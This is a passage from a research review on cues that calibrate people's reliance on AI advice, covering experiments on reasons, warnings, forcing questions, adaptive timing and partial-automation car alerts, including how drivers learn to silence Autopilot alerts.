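Counting all of a person's disagreements with the AI avoids this problem because the researchers assigned people to groups at random. On that count, people given adaptive reasons still did better in almost every setting, but the differences were smaller for counter-reasons. Srinivasan and Thomason did not run significance tests on supporting reasons across all disagreements, so the fairest comparison remains untested. They pointed out that the groups got identical treatment whenever trust was not low, which explains why the differences would be smaller.

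The groups were also small, with 30 laypeople or 20 doctors in each, and few people had low or high trust often enough to give a stable result. The researchers calculated error rates for each person, excluding anyone with fewer than three relevant decisions. In most groups, this left fewer than ten people for measuring over-reliance or under-reliance at low or high trust. The trends looked similar, but a few unusual people could have shaped them.

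Asking people to rate their trust does not seem to have distorted their behaviour. In a separate check, accuracy was 61.9% among people who gave ratings and 60.2% among those who did not. The larger obstacles are that the cues depended on these ratings, which systems still infer poorly, and that the ratings drew on feedback most workplaces don't provide.

High trust may also be justified. Srinivasan and Thomason point out that it may do little harm when the AI is much more accurate than the person. In these experiments the two were similarly accurate, so people had a fair chance of catching the AI's mistakes. If the AI were right 95% of the time and the person 70%, most counter-reasons shown at high trust would be arguments against correct answers the person had accepted.

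### When does a reason help?

A reason seems to help when it makes the AI's answer easier to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments with a total of 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch. Welzel and Vincent similarly describe people weighing the effort of checking against its benefits. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, add that people may accept an answer unchecked when the task demands more time and attention than they can spare.

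The form of the reason also matters. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 radiologists 20 cases each, with or without advice from GPT-4. Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Those who saw a list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification, were only 2.5 points more accurate than those without AI, a difference that could be due to chance.

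Although the list showed alternatives, radiologists gave its top diagnosis 63% to 80% of the time when that diagnosis was wrong, depending on whether the explanation was also wrong. With step-by-step reasoning, they gave the AI's wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options can seem like a complete set, so doctors stop looking for a sixth.

A list of alternatives also differs from a counter-reason, which points to something the AI's top choice doesn't explain. In one example, the list in effect defended the top choice by explaining why each of the other four diagnoses fitted the patient less well. In one of Srinivasan and Thomason's cases, the AI diagnosed laryngitis in a seven-year-old boy, and the counter-reason was the pain in his right tonsil and under his jaw. A doctor can quickly judge whether the pain matters.

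The formats in the radiology study are hard to compare because GPT-4's accuracy differed between them. It was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, but its first choice on the list was right in only 65%. The rates for wrong advice are therefore based on four to seven cases per format, and not always the same cases. Step-by-step reasoning still did better after the researchers adjusted statistically for these differences. But when they kept only the cases in which the advice was equally right or wrong in every format, its advantage was no longer statistically significant.

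### Questions in place of pauses

A pause gives people time to think but doesn't require them to use it. Some later designs require people to answer a question before they can continue.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tried this with 214 people who reviewed an AI's work on five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. For each task, the AI produced a plan and a draft that followed it. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. Before giving their verdict, one group had to say what the AI had assumed in one step of the plan. A second group picked the most important step and said what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a control group just clicked "Proceed".

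People who answered the question about assumptions over-relied least, and those who answered the "what if" question over-relied most. Only the difference between these two groups was significant, so neither question did significantly better than the "Proceed" button. Asking both questions brought no extra benefit. Participants rated the "what if" question as more helpful, so users' opinions may be a poor guide to choosing a cue.

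A second analysis, which allowed for differences between people and tasks, contradicts the raw data. The group asked about assumptions was the most accurate in the raw data, but in this analysis it had lower odds of a correct verdict than the group asked no question (an odds ratio of 0.45). The analysis exactly reverses the order of all four groups. It also reverses the effect of planted errors, which appear to make the tasks easier. One possible explanation is that the statistical model was predicting mistakes and the researchers read its output as correct answers. Until someone resolves the conflict, the experiment is weak evidence for either question.

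Other results for forcing are mixed too. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce an AI's influence on people's judgements of whether psychiatric patients would become violent. The designs were least effective for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. *AI Watchdog* also cites a study in which people judged claims better when the system phrased its assessment as a question than when it explained its reasoning. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles that language models play in decisions, notes that forcing can make people defer to the AI more.

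*To Rely or Not to Rely?* tested a gentler kind of forcing. The language model's advice implied an answer without stating it, so people had to read the argument to learn what the model recommended. This requires more attention than a highlighted answer, but it also makes correct advice slower to use. Implying the answer did not significantly improve appropriate reliance. The plain disclaimer in the same study did, but the researchers acknowledged that its effect might not last in long-term use.

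### Warnings that carry information

A warning can be more useful when it includes an estimate of how likely the AI is to be wrong. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 72 doctors received six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. A control group saw only the recommendations. The other doctors also saw ChatGPT's score on a standard test, along with an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. To produce each rating, the system averaged ratings from three language models from different families.

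Reviewers who didn't know which group each doctor was in scored the doctors' reasoning 7.6 percentage points higher in the group with the signals (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate the effect of the test score from that of the traffic light, because every doctor in that group saw both. Half of the recommendations were wrong, so a cue that merely made doctors more sceptical could also have raised their scores. Still, the traffic light had an advantage over a fixed disclaimer because its colour could change from case to case.

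The wording of a warning can change its effect even when the meaning stays the same. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), people classified images of fictional tissue samples with an AI that made systematic mistakes. Those told that the AI was wrong 20% of the time followed fewer of its bad suggestions than those told that it was right 80% of the time. In a later experiment, people who saw a more general warning, which didn't identify the AI's mistakes, were also less likely to copy its bias, but they still made more mistakes than people who had no AI.

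### What each cue asks of the user

The main difference between the cues is how much work they leave to the person who sees them.

| Cue | What the person gets | What the person still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Warning sign or tone | A hint that something may be wrong | Find out what is wrong and decide what to do |
| Stated error rate | The AI's average reliability | Judge whether this case is typical |
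| Traffic light | An estimate for this answer | Find the mistake if the light is red |
| Supporting reason | An argument for the AI's answer | Check whether the argument holds |
| Counter-reason | A possible flaw in the answer | Check whether the flaw is real |
| Forced pause | Time | Think of something to check |
| Forced question | A part of the AI's work to examine | Come up with a reply before going on |
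| Answering first | No advice until they have answered | Do the whole task |

Someone who is tired, rushed or unfamiliar with the subject may not be able to make much use of a pause or a warning sign. A counter-reason leaves the person less to work out, but the AI has to find a good objection. If it raises a trivial point and misses the real error, the person may check that point, find nothing wrong and accept the answer with more confidence than before.

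### Naming the next step

The effort of checking may also explain why a cue that names a next action can work better than one that only signals danger. In the first drone experiment, the sentence that worked better than the warning triangle questioned a choice between two buttons, so anyone who doubted the choice knew at once what else to do. The same sentence would be much less useful to a doctor choosing among dozens of diagnoses.

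A cue that names an action probably works better when the action is specific. CRiDiT's warning to verify the output carefully left people to decide which claim to check, where to check it and how long to spend. "Compare this admission price with the museum's website" would ask for the same kind of care but spare people most of those decisions. Nobody appears to have compared vague and specific cues that were otherwise the same, so this is still a plausible guess.

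Cues that tell people what to do are risky because people may follow them even when the cues are wrong. In *Just Following AI Orders*, a 2022 experiment, clinicians and non-experts decided whether to send medical help or the police to people in a mental health crisis. Without advice, their decisions showed no racial or religious bias. When a biased AI told them what to do, they called the police more often for African-American and Muslim men.

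For other participants, the same kind of biased system only flagged a perceived risk of violence and did not tell them whom to call, according to MIT EECS's *Subtle biases in AI can influence emergency decisions*. These participants kept making the unbiased decisions they would have made alone. The AI's errors influenced them less when its message was less direct, but the same independence could also lead people to ignore a correct flag.

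A designer might get some of both advantages by suggesting a specific check and leaving the decision to the person. "Ask whether anyone has a weapon" prompts a question whose answer could change the person's mind in either direction, whereas "Send the police" makes the decision for them. If the cue is a false alarm, the person loses a few seconds on a needless question but isn't steered into a bad decision.

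## When should a cue appear, and for whom?

A cue should appear when the mistakes it is likely to correct outweigh the good choices it may reverse and the time it takes. That depends on how likely the person is to be wrong and how they respond to cues, so a cue that helps one user may hinder another on the same case.

### The break-even point

The rule needs three numbers. The first is *p*, the chance that the person's choice is misplaced, meaning that they are relying on the AI when they shouldn't or ignoring it when they should rely on it. The other two are *f*, the share of misplaced choices that the cue fixes, and *s*, the share of good choices that it spoils. Leaving time aside, the cue helps on average when

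*pf* > (1 − *p*)*s*,

which is the same as *p* > *s* / (*f* + *s*).

Suppose a cue fixes a third of misplaced choices and spoils a tenth of good ones. On average, it fixes more choices than it spoils only when the chance of misplaced reliance exceeds 3/13, or about 23%. For example, showing the cue for each of 100 choices fixes about 7 and spoils 8 if 20 are misplaced, but fixes 10 and spoils 7 if 30 are misplaced.

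The time people spend on each cue raises the break-even point, to about 28% if that time is worth 2% of a correct choice. High stakes can lower it. If accepting a wrong answer did five times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the break-even point for a cue against over-reliance with the same values of *f* and *s* would be about 6%.

A detector that raises many false alarms can therefore still be useful. The detector in the earlier example flagged 24 of 100 choices, 12 of them wrongly. Showing this cue for all 24 would fix 4 mistakes and cause about 1. But when people over-relied in only 17 of 1,000 cases, only about 6% of the same detector's flags were right, far below the break-even point. Across those 1,000 cases, the cue would fix about 3 mistakes and cause about 15.

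Designers can find *f* and *s* only by trying the cue on people, much as Giacchetta and colleagues did with an AI's predictions.

### Pred-RC predicts what a cue will do

Okamura and Yamada's drone system gave a cue when a person's choices looked wrong, whether or not the cue was likely to work. Pred-RC, the method introduced in *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction* (Fukuchi and Yamada, 2023), predicts how a cue would change the person's choice before giving it.

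They tested it with CAPTCHAs, the images of distorted characters that websites use to tell people from bots. For each of 60 images, participants chose whether to type the characters themselves or leave them to an AI. The AI could read about half of them, and it was much better at some styles than others because the researchers had trained it on only two of the four. The cue, shown before the person chose, was the AI's confidence in its answer.

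For each image, Pred-RC works in four steps:

1. It estimates the AI's chance of reading the image correctly.
2. It predicts how likely the person is to choose the AI with the cue, and how likely without it.
3. It measures the gap between each of these predictions and the AI's chance of success.
4. It shows the cue if doing so would narrow the gap by more than a set threshold.

Raising the threshold reduces the number of cues. (The inequality printed in the paper appears to be the wrong way round. The steps here follow its text.)

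For one image, the AI had an 85.4% chance of success. Pred-RC predicted a 65.7% chance that the participant would choose the AI with the cue and a 34.9% chance without it. The cue would bring the chance of choosing the AI closer to the AI's chance of success, narrowing the gap from 50.5 percentage points to 19.7, so Pred-RC showed it. The participant chose the AI, which read the image correctly.

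The predictions came from a neural network that used the person's earlier choices and the cues they had seen. When people had typed an answer, it also used whether their answer matched the AI's. Fukuchi and Yamada trained the network on data from 151 people who had seen cues at random, on anywhere from none to all of their images. In tests on people left out of the training, it predicted 81.6% of choices correctly.

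Another 52 people did the task with Pred-RC choosing when to show the cue. The researchers scored how well people's choices matched the AI's ability, so the best strategy was to give the AI the images it could read and do the rest themselves. Scores fell with fewer cues when the cues appeared at random, but changed little when Pred-RC chose when to show them. The difference between the two trends was statistically significant (*p* = 0.007).

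The random group was the 151 people from the earlier data collection, so the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two groups. Similar shares of recruits failed the comprehension test in both rounds (40% and 43%), but the Pred-RC group was about four years younger on average and included fewer women. These differences may not matter, but a new random group would have made the result more convincing.

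Pred-RC also made mistakes. One participant watched the AI misread three images in a row and then stopped using it. On the fifth image, Pred-RC still predicted a 96% chance that the participant would choose the AI, with or without the cue. It showed no cue, and the participant typed the answer to an image that the AI would have read correctly. Fukuchi and Yamada suspect the network had learned that people usually let the AI read images with a blue background, which it was good at, and gave too little weight to what this participant had just seen.

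### Matching the AI's success rate is not the best target

Pred-RC doesn't account for how good the person is at the task, as Fukuchi and Yamada acknowledge. If the AI has an 80% chance of reading an image correctly and the person has a 95% chance, the person should read it. Pred-RC would still tend to show a cue that brought the person's chance of choosing the AI closer to 80%.

Matching how often a person chooses the AI to the AI's success rate can be a mistake, even when the AI is clearly better. Suppose the AI has a 70% chance of success and the person has a 40% chance. The person should choose the AI every time, but Pred-RC would count that as a 30-point gap between the person's reliance and the AI's success rate. It would favour a cue that lowered the chance of choosing the AI to 70%, which would cut expected accuracy from 70% to 61%. This probably mattered little in the experiment,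 because the AI's estimated chances of success were mostly close to 0% or 100%.

A better target would be expected accuracy with and without the cue:

*rA* + (1 − *r*)*H*.

Here *r* is the predicted chance that the person chooses the AI, and *A* and *H* are the AI's and the person's chances of success. Participants were right on 84.4% of the images they typed themselves. If the participant who saw the successful cue described above was typical, the cue raised expected accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points by this measure, although it may have saved some typing.

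### Do the same people keep over-relying?

If some people over-rely much more than others, a system could give them more cues and leave the rest alone. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) looked for such differences using alien-patient puzzles like those later used in the work on probe questions. They split participants into a more and a less over-reliant half and checked whether people stayed in the same half throughout the session.

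In an experiment with 316 people, behaviour in the first ten minutes predicted behaviour in the last ten, with or without a timer. Judging from the reported test statistics, roughly two-thirds of people stayed in the same half of the group, compared with 50% by chance. This is good evidence of a stable tendency, but a system that sorted people this way would misjudge about one in three. In the later study, two easy probe questions sorted people much more accurately.

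The tendency can also change with working conditions. In another experiment, with 159 people, the timer switched on or off every five minutes. People's over-reliance in the first block predicted their behaviour in the other three only when the first block had a timer. Once people had experienced time pressure, they seemed to settle into a faster way of working and keep to it after the timer was gone. A system that assessed hospital staff on a quiet morning might therefore misjudge them on a busy night.

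These sessions lasted only 20 minutes, so they can't show whether someone who over-relies today will do so next week. Swaroop and colleagues also found that none of the Big Five personality traits, nor enjoyment of effortful thinking, significantly predicted over-reliance. They measured each trait with only a few questions, so they could have missed weak links. For now, a system would have to learn about people from how they work.

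In the experiment with 316 people, the less over-reliant half were more accurate with the AI's help than either the AI alone or people working alone, while the more over-reliant half generally were not. The results were much the same when the researchers grouped people by their over-reliance in the first ten minutes and scored them on the last ten, so the way the groups were formed doesn't alone explain the difference.

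### Before, during or after the choice

A system that gives a cue before someone chooses has to predict the choice. Pred-RC got almost one in five of those predictions wrong. A cue that appears after the person has chosen, like the drone's, needs no prediction, but to act on it the person has to reconsider a decision they have already made. Once the outcome is known, it may be certain that the person made a mistake, but a cue given then can help only with later cases.

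Nobody appears to have compared the same cue at all three moments. The closest evidence comes from Swaroop and colleagues' experiment on the timing of the AI's advice, in which some people saw the AI's recommendation along with the puzzle and others saw it only after giving a first answer. Over-reliance here means giving the same answer as the AI when a better one existed.

| Timer | When the advice appeared | Accuracy | Seconds per puzzle | Over-reliance |
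|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | With the puzzle | 77% | 76 | 41% |
| No | After a first answer | 79% | 79 | 36% |
| Yes | With the puzzle | 74% | 41 | 59% |
| Yes | After a first answer | 76% | 55 | 44% |

When there was no timer, it made no significant difference when the AI's advice appeared. Under a timer, people who answered before seeing the advice over-relied less, but they took 14 seconds longer per puzzle and were not significantly more accurate. People can avoid the AI's mistake and still miss the best answer, and those who had already worked out an answer may also have rejected more good advice. For someone with a queue of patients, the benefit could be too small to justify the extra 14 seconds.

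Delaying the advice seemed more worthwhile for some people than for others. Swaroop and colleagues also had a group in which each puzzle was randomly assigned to show the advice before people gave their own answer, after it or not at all. Under time pressure, the more over-reliant people in that group got 55% of hard puzzles right when the advice came first and 70% when it came after their own answer. On easy puzzles, the delay only slowed them down. The less over-reliant people did about as well on hard puzzles with immediate advice as with delayed advice, and they worked faster with immediate advice.

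This suggests making people answer first only when they tend to over-rely and the case is hard. But the researchers explored these differences after the experiment and did not test a system that matched the timing to the person.

### Learning what helps each person

A system can also try different kinds of support and record the results to learn when to offer it. One common method is a contextual bandit, an algorithm that increasingly chooses whatever has worked best in similar situations but still occasionally tries the alternatives.

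Bhatt and colleagues used this method in Modiste, their tool for personalising support. For each new case, Modiste estimates the person's error rate with each kind of support from their results on similar cases. It then picks the kind with the lowest estimate, after adjusting the estimates to favour kinds it has rarely tried. Eighty people used Modiste or one of several fixed policies, on either 100 pictures or 60 exam questions.

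Each picture showed an animal, and people saw it with a model's prediction, a summary of other people's answers, or no help. The researchers had degraded the images so that each kind of support worked well for some animals and badly for others. People made fewer errors with the better of two versions of Modiste than with any fixed policy, including one based on what had worked for earlier users.

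With the exam questions, Modiste chose between showing people a language model's answer and having them work alone. It did no better than always showing the answer, because most people were better off with the model. Personalising support helps only if the best kind of support differs between cases or people. The groups were also very small, with five people per version for the pictures and ten for the exam questions. Modiste also had to be given the right answer after every case.

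A new user has no history for such a tool to learn from. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) used data from other people instead. First, 142 participants chose between two exercise plans for fictional people with different goals and medical conditions. They received one of four kinds of support at random: none, an explanation without a recommendation, a recommendation with an explanation, or a button that showed both.

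The researchers then divided the decisions into 64 situations by topic, the person's knowledge, how much they enjoyed effortful thinking, and whether the AI was right. When accuracy was the only goal, the algorithm in effect chose the support that had led to the most correct answers in each situation. The data included 3,408 supported decisions, or about 13 for each kind of support in each situation, so many of the estimates must have been rough.

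In a test with 964 new people, the policy still led to significantly higher accuracy than always giving a recommendation with an explanation, always giving an explanation alone, or choosing the support at random. People who enjoy effortful thinking less reached 77% accuracy under the policy, compared with 73% for the AI alone.

However, the policy used information about whether the AI was right, which a real system would lack. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that this simplification is unrealistic. The policy often withheld the AI's advice when it was wrong. The result is best read as an estimate of what well-chosen support could achieve if a system could detect the AI's errors perfectly.

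They also trained policies to help people learn the task, which was harder. In a first experiment with 316 people, those who get less enjoyment from effortful thinking learned more with such a policy than with the one designed for accuracy. In the larger experiment, the policies made no significant difference to learning.

The same form of support can work very differently for different people. Among the 142 participants, those who enjoy effortful thinking clicked to see the advice 52% of the time when it was available on demand, compared with 21% for the others. For the second group, having the button was close to having no advice, which helps when the AI is wrong and hurts when it is right.

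Learned signals may also help people directly. *Dynamic Trust Calibration* (Henrique, 2026) used a contextual bandit to build an indicator of when to trust an AI. In a study with 500 participants, performance improved significantly when people could see the indicator.

### What should the system learn from?

A system that adapts to what people do without checking whether they were right can adjust in the wrong direction. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* (Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI that labelled pictures and asked its human partner for help when its confidence fell below a threshold, initially 50%. The threshold dropped by five points if the person ignored a request and rose by five if they stepped in without being asked.

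These adjustments make sense for a partner with good judgement, but someone who over-relies on the AI and ignores justified requests would get fewer of them. After four ignored requests, the threshold would be 30%, so the AI would no longer ask for help with a picture on which it was 40% confident. The experiment could not show how often this happens, because only eight people took part in each round and the main comparison was between two ways of estimating the AI's confidence.

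Withholding support can also change how people use it when it returns. In Swaroop and colleagues' untimed sessions, people who saw the AI's recommendation on only some puzzles over-relied on it more than people who saw it every time. This difference did not appear under time pressure, when people already over-relied more. Hiding advice when the AI seems unreliable might therefore make people less careful with the advice they still see.

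### Was it the timing or the number of cues?

To show that timing matters, an experiment needs a control group that gets the same number of cues at random moments. Without that group, if people with adaptive cues do better than people with no cues, the improvement could come from the timing or from being reminded occasionally.

In *Access Timing as Scaffolding*, Rotter, Benazet i Montobbio and Hernández-Leo (2026) had 105 students read three short texts and answer questions about them. One group could always use a chatbot, a second could use it only when an algorithm allowed it, and a third could never use it. On a later test without the chatbot, the group with constant access averaged 4.0 points out of 8, compared with 5.1 for the group whose access the algorithm controlled and 5.3 for the group with no access.

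Students whose chatbot access was timed by an algorithm did significantly better than those with constant access, but no better than those with none. They also used the chatbot much less than the constant-access group, averaging 2.5 requests each rather than 11.3, and 43% of them never used it. The algorithm may have chosen good moments, or students may have learned more because they used the chatbot less. A group given the same amount of access at random times could have distinguished between these explanations.

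The invented cue from the start of this section shows what such a control can reveal. Suppose again that 20 of 100 choices are misplaced, and that two groups each get 24 cues. One group gets them at random, and the other gets them when the detector triggers them.

| Group | Cues for misplaced choices | Cues for good choices | Fixed | Spoiled | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cues | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
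| Random timing | 4.8 | 19.2 | 1.6 | 1.9 | −0.3 |
| Detector | 12 | 12 | 4.0 | 1.2 | +2.8 |

Here the benefit comes entirely from the timing, because the same number of cues shown at random times does slightly more harm than good. If cues worked mainly by keeping people alert for the next few minutes, the random group would gain almost as much as the detector's group, and a simple timer would be enough. A group without cues is still necessary, because a useless adaptive system could look good by comparison if random cues did harm.

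Automation researchers used this kind of control long before today's AI. *Empirical Analysis of EEG and ERPs for Psychophysiological Adaptive Task Allocation* (Prinzel, Pope and colleagues, 2001) describes a NASA experiment in which 36 people did a tracking task that switched between manual and automatic control. For one group, the switches depended on each person's own brain activity. Each member of a second, "yoked" group got the same sequence of switches as someone in the first, and a third group got a random sequence. The first group tracked more accurately than either of the others and found the work less demanding.

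In a later experiment with 40 students, however, Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues found no significant difference in performance between an adaptive group and a yoked group (*A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*). People prone to complacency about automation did understand the situation better with the adaptive system. Both experiments changed who was in control rather than giving people cues, so they are more useful as examples of how to test timing than as evidence on whether well-timed cues work.

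Few experiments on reliance cues have included a control group that gets the same number of cues at other times. Srinivasan and Thomason had no such group for the reasons they showed. Buçinca and colleagues included random support, but their accuracy policy withheld help more often, so the amount of support differed as well as the timing. Pred-RC's comparison accounted for the number of cues, but its random group came from earlier data.

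*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) gives a reason to test adaptive cues against a fixed-schedule control. It describes attempts to keep characters played by language models consistent over long simulated conversations, with no human users. When the interventions had the same content, adaptive timing worked no better overall than a fixed schedule and needed at least as many interventions. One explanation it offers is that a system triggered by drift can react only after the drift has begun. The result may not carry over to people, but a cue that waits for signs of over-reliance can also appear only after the over-reliance has begun.

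Yoked and random schedules also test different things. In the first drone experiment, the storm came at the same checkpoint for everyone, so a yoked partner would have received most of the cues during the storm too. Adding a yoked group would therefore have tested whether the system needed to monitor each user. A random schedule would have spread the cues across good and bad weather, which would have tested whether their timing mattered.

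## What has been learned from cars?

Drivers usually respond to an attention alert within a few seconds, but some soon learn to silence the alerts without watching the road any more closely. This evidence comes from people who drove for weeks on real roads, whereas most of the experiments with drones, puzzles and diagnoses lasted less than an hour.

A car with partial (Level 2) automation steers within its lane and keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. The car monitors the driver's hands, eyes or both. If the driver seems to have stopped supervising, the car shows a message, then adds sounds, and in some models then slows down and switches the automation off.

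More than half of the new models on sale in 2023 offered partial automation, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US non-profit research group. By late 2026, drivers had covered a billion miles hands-free with Ford's system alone, Dnistran reports in *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*.

### A car that adjusts the driver's trust

Production cars respond to what drivers do with their hands and eyes. Azevedo-Sa (2020) proposed a car that also responds to how much the driver trusts it. The proposal is for Level 3 automation, in which the car drives itself under some conditions and signals the driver to take over when it can't handle the situation. Until then the driver is allowed to look away, so doing so is no longer a sign that something is wrong.

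Researchers developed this approach in simulators. A photograph in the Automotive Research Center's *ARC Team Explores Drivers’ Trust in Automated Cars* (2020) shows a typical set-up at the University of Michigan, with a participant at the wheel searching for something on a touchscreen while the car drives. In this setting, a system can estimate trust from how much of the time the driver leaves the automation on, how much of the time they look at the side task, and how well they do at it. This assumes that all three rise with trust.

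A Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking something that can't be measured directly, combines these signals in two steps. It first predicts how the latest event will have changed the driver's trust. A false alarm about an obstacle should lower it, for example, and so should a missed obstacle. It then corrects the prediction using the driver's behaviour. In simplified form,

new estimate = predicted trust + *K* × (trust implied by behaviour − predicted trust).

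*K* lies between 0 and 1, and is higher the more reliable behaviour is compared with the prediction. Suppose the filter predicts a trust of 60 out of 100, but the driver is behaving like someone with a trust of 80. If *K* is 0.25, the estimate moves a quarter of the way from 60 to 80, to 65. Researchers have fitted a filter of this kind to data from 80 people in a simulated Level 3 car, who rated their trust so that the model could learn how behaviour relates to it. Once fitted, the filter can estimate trust from behaviour without asking drivers for ratings.

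Azevedo-Sa's car encourages drivers who trust it less than its abilities warrant and warns those who trust it more. Trust rose in the first group and fell in the second, and the average period of miscalibrated trust became about 40% shorter.

The 40% cut is a result about trust. It doesn't show that people drove better, took over sooner or scored higher on the side task. Azevedo-Sa claims only that the method has the potential to improve the performance and safety of driver and car together. In another Michigan simulator study, drivers trusted the car more and did better at a side task when the car told them more about upcoming situations, according to Michigan Robotics' *Building trust between driverless car and driver*. But more trust is an improvement only if the driver had too little to begin with.

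Estimating trust from behaviour also has weaknesses. Someone who is quick at the side task may look more trusting than someone who is slow. The filter also needs data on which warnings were false and which obstacles the car missed. A simulator can supply that data, but a real car often can't detect its own misses. And because trust and reliance are only loosely linked, behaviour is an imperfect guide to what a driver believes. *Real-time Trust Prediction in Conditionally Automated Driving Using Physiological Measures* (2022) uses bodily signals instead, and suggests adapting a general model of drivers to each individual.

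### Fourteen drivers and 3,858 alerts

*Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed evidence from production cars. Fourteen people who had never used partial automation were each lent a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month and given 90 minutes of training. Cameras recorded their faces, their hands and the road. The drivers covered 12,161 miles with Tesla's Autopilot switched on.

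At that time, Autopilot measured attention only by checking for a slight turning force on the steering wheel. If it detected none, a small picture of hands on a wheel appeared on the central screen, with a flashing blue light and an instruction to turn the wheel slightly. If the driver didn't respond, the picture turned red and the car sounded one tone, then two. In the last stage, the tone became continuous, the car slowed, and the driver lost access to Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

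The 14 drivers triggered 3,858 alerts, or one every 3.2 miles. At motorway speed that is about one every three minutes. Drivers stopped 98% of the alerts at the first, silent stage.

| Week | First-stage alerts per 1,000 miles | Escalated alerts per 1,000 miles | Lockouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 1 |

Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of escalated alerts fell by 64% (95% confidence interval 23% to 83%), but the rate of first-stage alerts rose by 26% (15% to 38%). Mueller and colleagues conclude that drivers had learned the timing of the sequence and were disengaging more often but more briefly, responding before the alerts became unpleasant.

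Many of the alerts were unnecessary because the driver was already holding the wheel, as the car required, but too lightly or too steadily for the sensor to detect. Drivers had at least one hand on the wheel at the start of 52% of the first-stage alerts in which the cameras showed their hands.

The share of needless alerts, those that began while the driver had a hand on the wheel, fell from 80% in the first week to 43% in the fourth. Combined with the rates in the table, these shares imply that needless alerts fell from about 210 to 140 per 1,000 miles, while alerts with both hands off the wheel rose from about 50 to 190. This calculation is rough because the cameras missed the hands in about a fifth of cases, but it suggests that alerts increased because drivers were letting go of the wheel, not because the sensor was making more mistakes.

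The early needless alerts may even have taught drivers who were already holding the wheel that holding it isn't enough but nudging it is. Mueller and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### Satisfying the sensor

A driver could stop an Autopilot alert without looking at the road. Most nudged the steering wheel, and in 126 cases they used a knee or another body part. In another 554 cases they turned a small dial on the wheel, which Autopilot also accepted as a sign of attention.

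The first-stage alert drew drivers' eyes away from the road and to the screen that displayed it. Drivers looked at the road 77% of the time in the ten seconds before the alert, 56% during it, and 74% afterwards.

Drivers took about 2.8 seconds to put a hand back on the wheel in both the first week and the fourth, but by the fourth week they took their hands off again about a second sooner once the alert stopped. Over the month, the share of time they spent looking away from both the road and the screen around first-stage alerts rose by 9 percentage points. So did the share of time they spent on other activities, such as using a phone or eating.

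IIHS president David Harkey says in *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) that drivers have learned that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds".

The study had no comparison group of drivers without alerts, who might have become even more distracted. The analysis covered only behaviour around the alerts, so it doesn't show how attentive people were for the rest of each trip. The drivers were getting used to a new car as well as to Autopilot, and a month may be too short for their habits to settle.

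IIHS describes a similar result from a second month-long study, of 29 people driving a Volvo S90. The car's Pilot Assist system also required hands on the wheel. All three groups of drivers spent more time eating, grooming or using electronics with the system on than with it off. Two groups became more distracted in the second half of the month. The third group drove after Volvo had updated the attention alerts, and its distraction stayed level but high, at more than 30% of the time. IIHS had recruited this group differently, so the study can't show whether the update helped.

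### Does a lockout work better?

A lockout, in which the driver loses access to the automation, is a much stronger cue than a message. Lockouts became rarer as the Tesla study went on, and Mueller and colleagues see this as evidence that lockouts deter misuse. But one driver had 12 of the 16 lockouts, so the trend mostly reflects that person's behavior. That driver may have become more careful, or may have learned to nudge the wheel in time to avoid a lockout.

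Drivers didn't always take in the message explaining the penalty. Three of the four who were locked out tried to switch Autopilot back on during the same trip, in two cases only two seconds later. In eight of the nine lockouts where the cameras showed the driver's hands, the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel, as instructed, when the first alert appeared. These drivers still missed or ignored a series of increasingly loud alerts, so hand position alone was a poor guide to whether they were paying attention.

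Mueller and colleagues suggest adapting the sequence to the driver. A car could respond sooner and more firmly to someone who has had several alerts on the same trip, or who lets go of the wheel as soon as each one stops. *Adaptive Driving Assistant Model (ADAM) for Advising Drivers of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) also notes that existing hands-off alerts are not personalised. Adapting the sequence in this way would be a simpler version of the approach in the previous section, since it needs only a record of recent alerts, but nobody has yet shown that it works on the road.

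### What raters ask for

In March 2024, IIHS published its first ratings of these safeguards. Its *automation safeguards test and rating protocol V1* starts from the principle that the driver's eyes should be on the road and their hands on the wheel or ready to grab it. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) gives the time limits, counted from when the driver disengages:

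- **10 seconds:** the car should be giving two kinds of alert at once, such as a sound and a message.
- **20 seconds:** it should have added a third kind or begun to slow down.
- **35 seconds:** it should be slowing down in any case. It should also call for help and block the automation for the rest of the drive.

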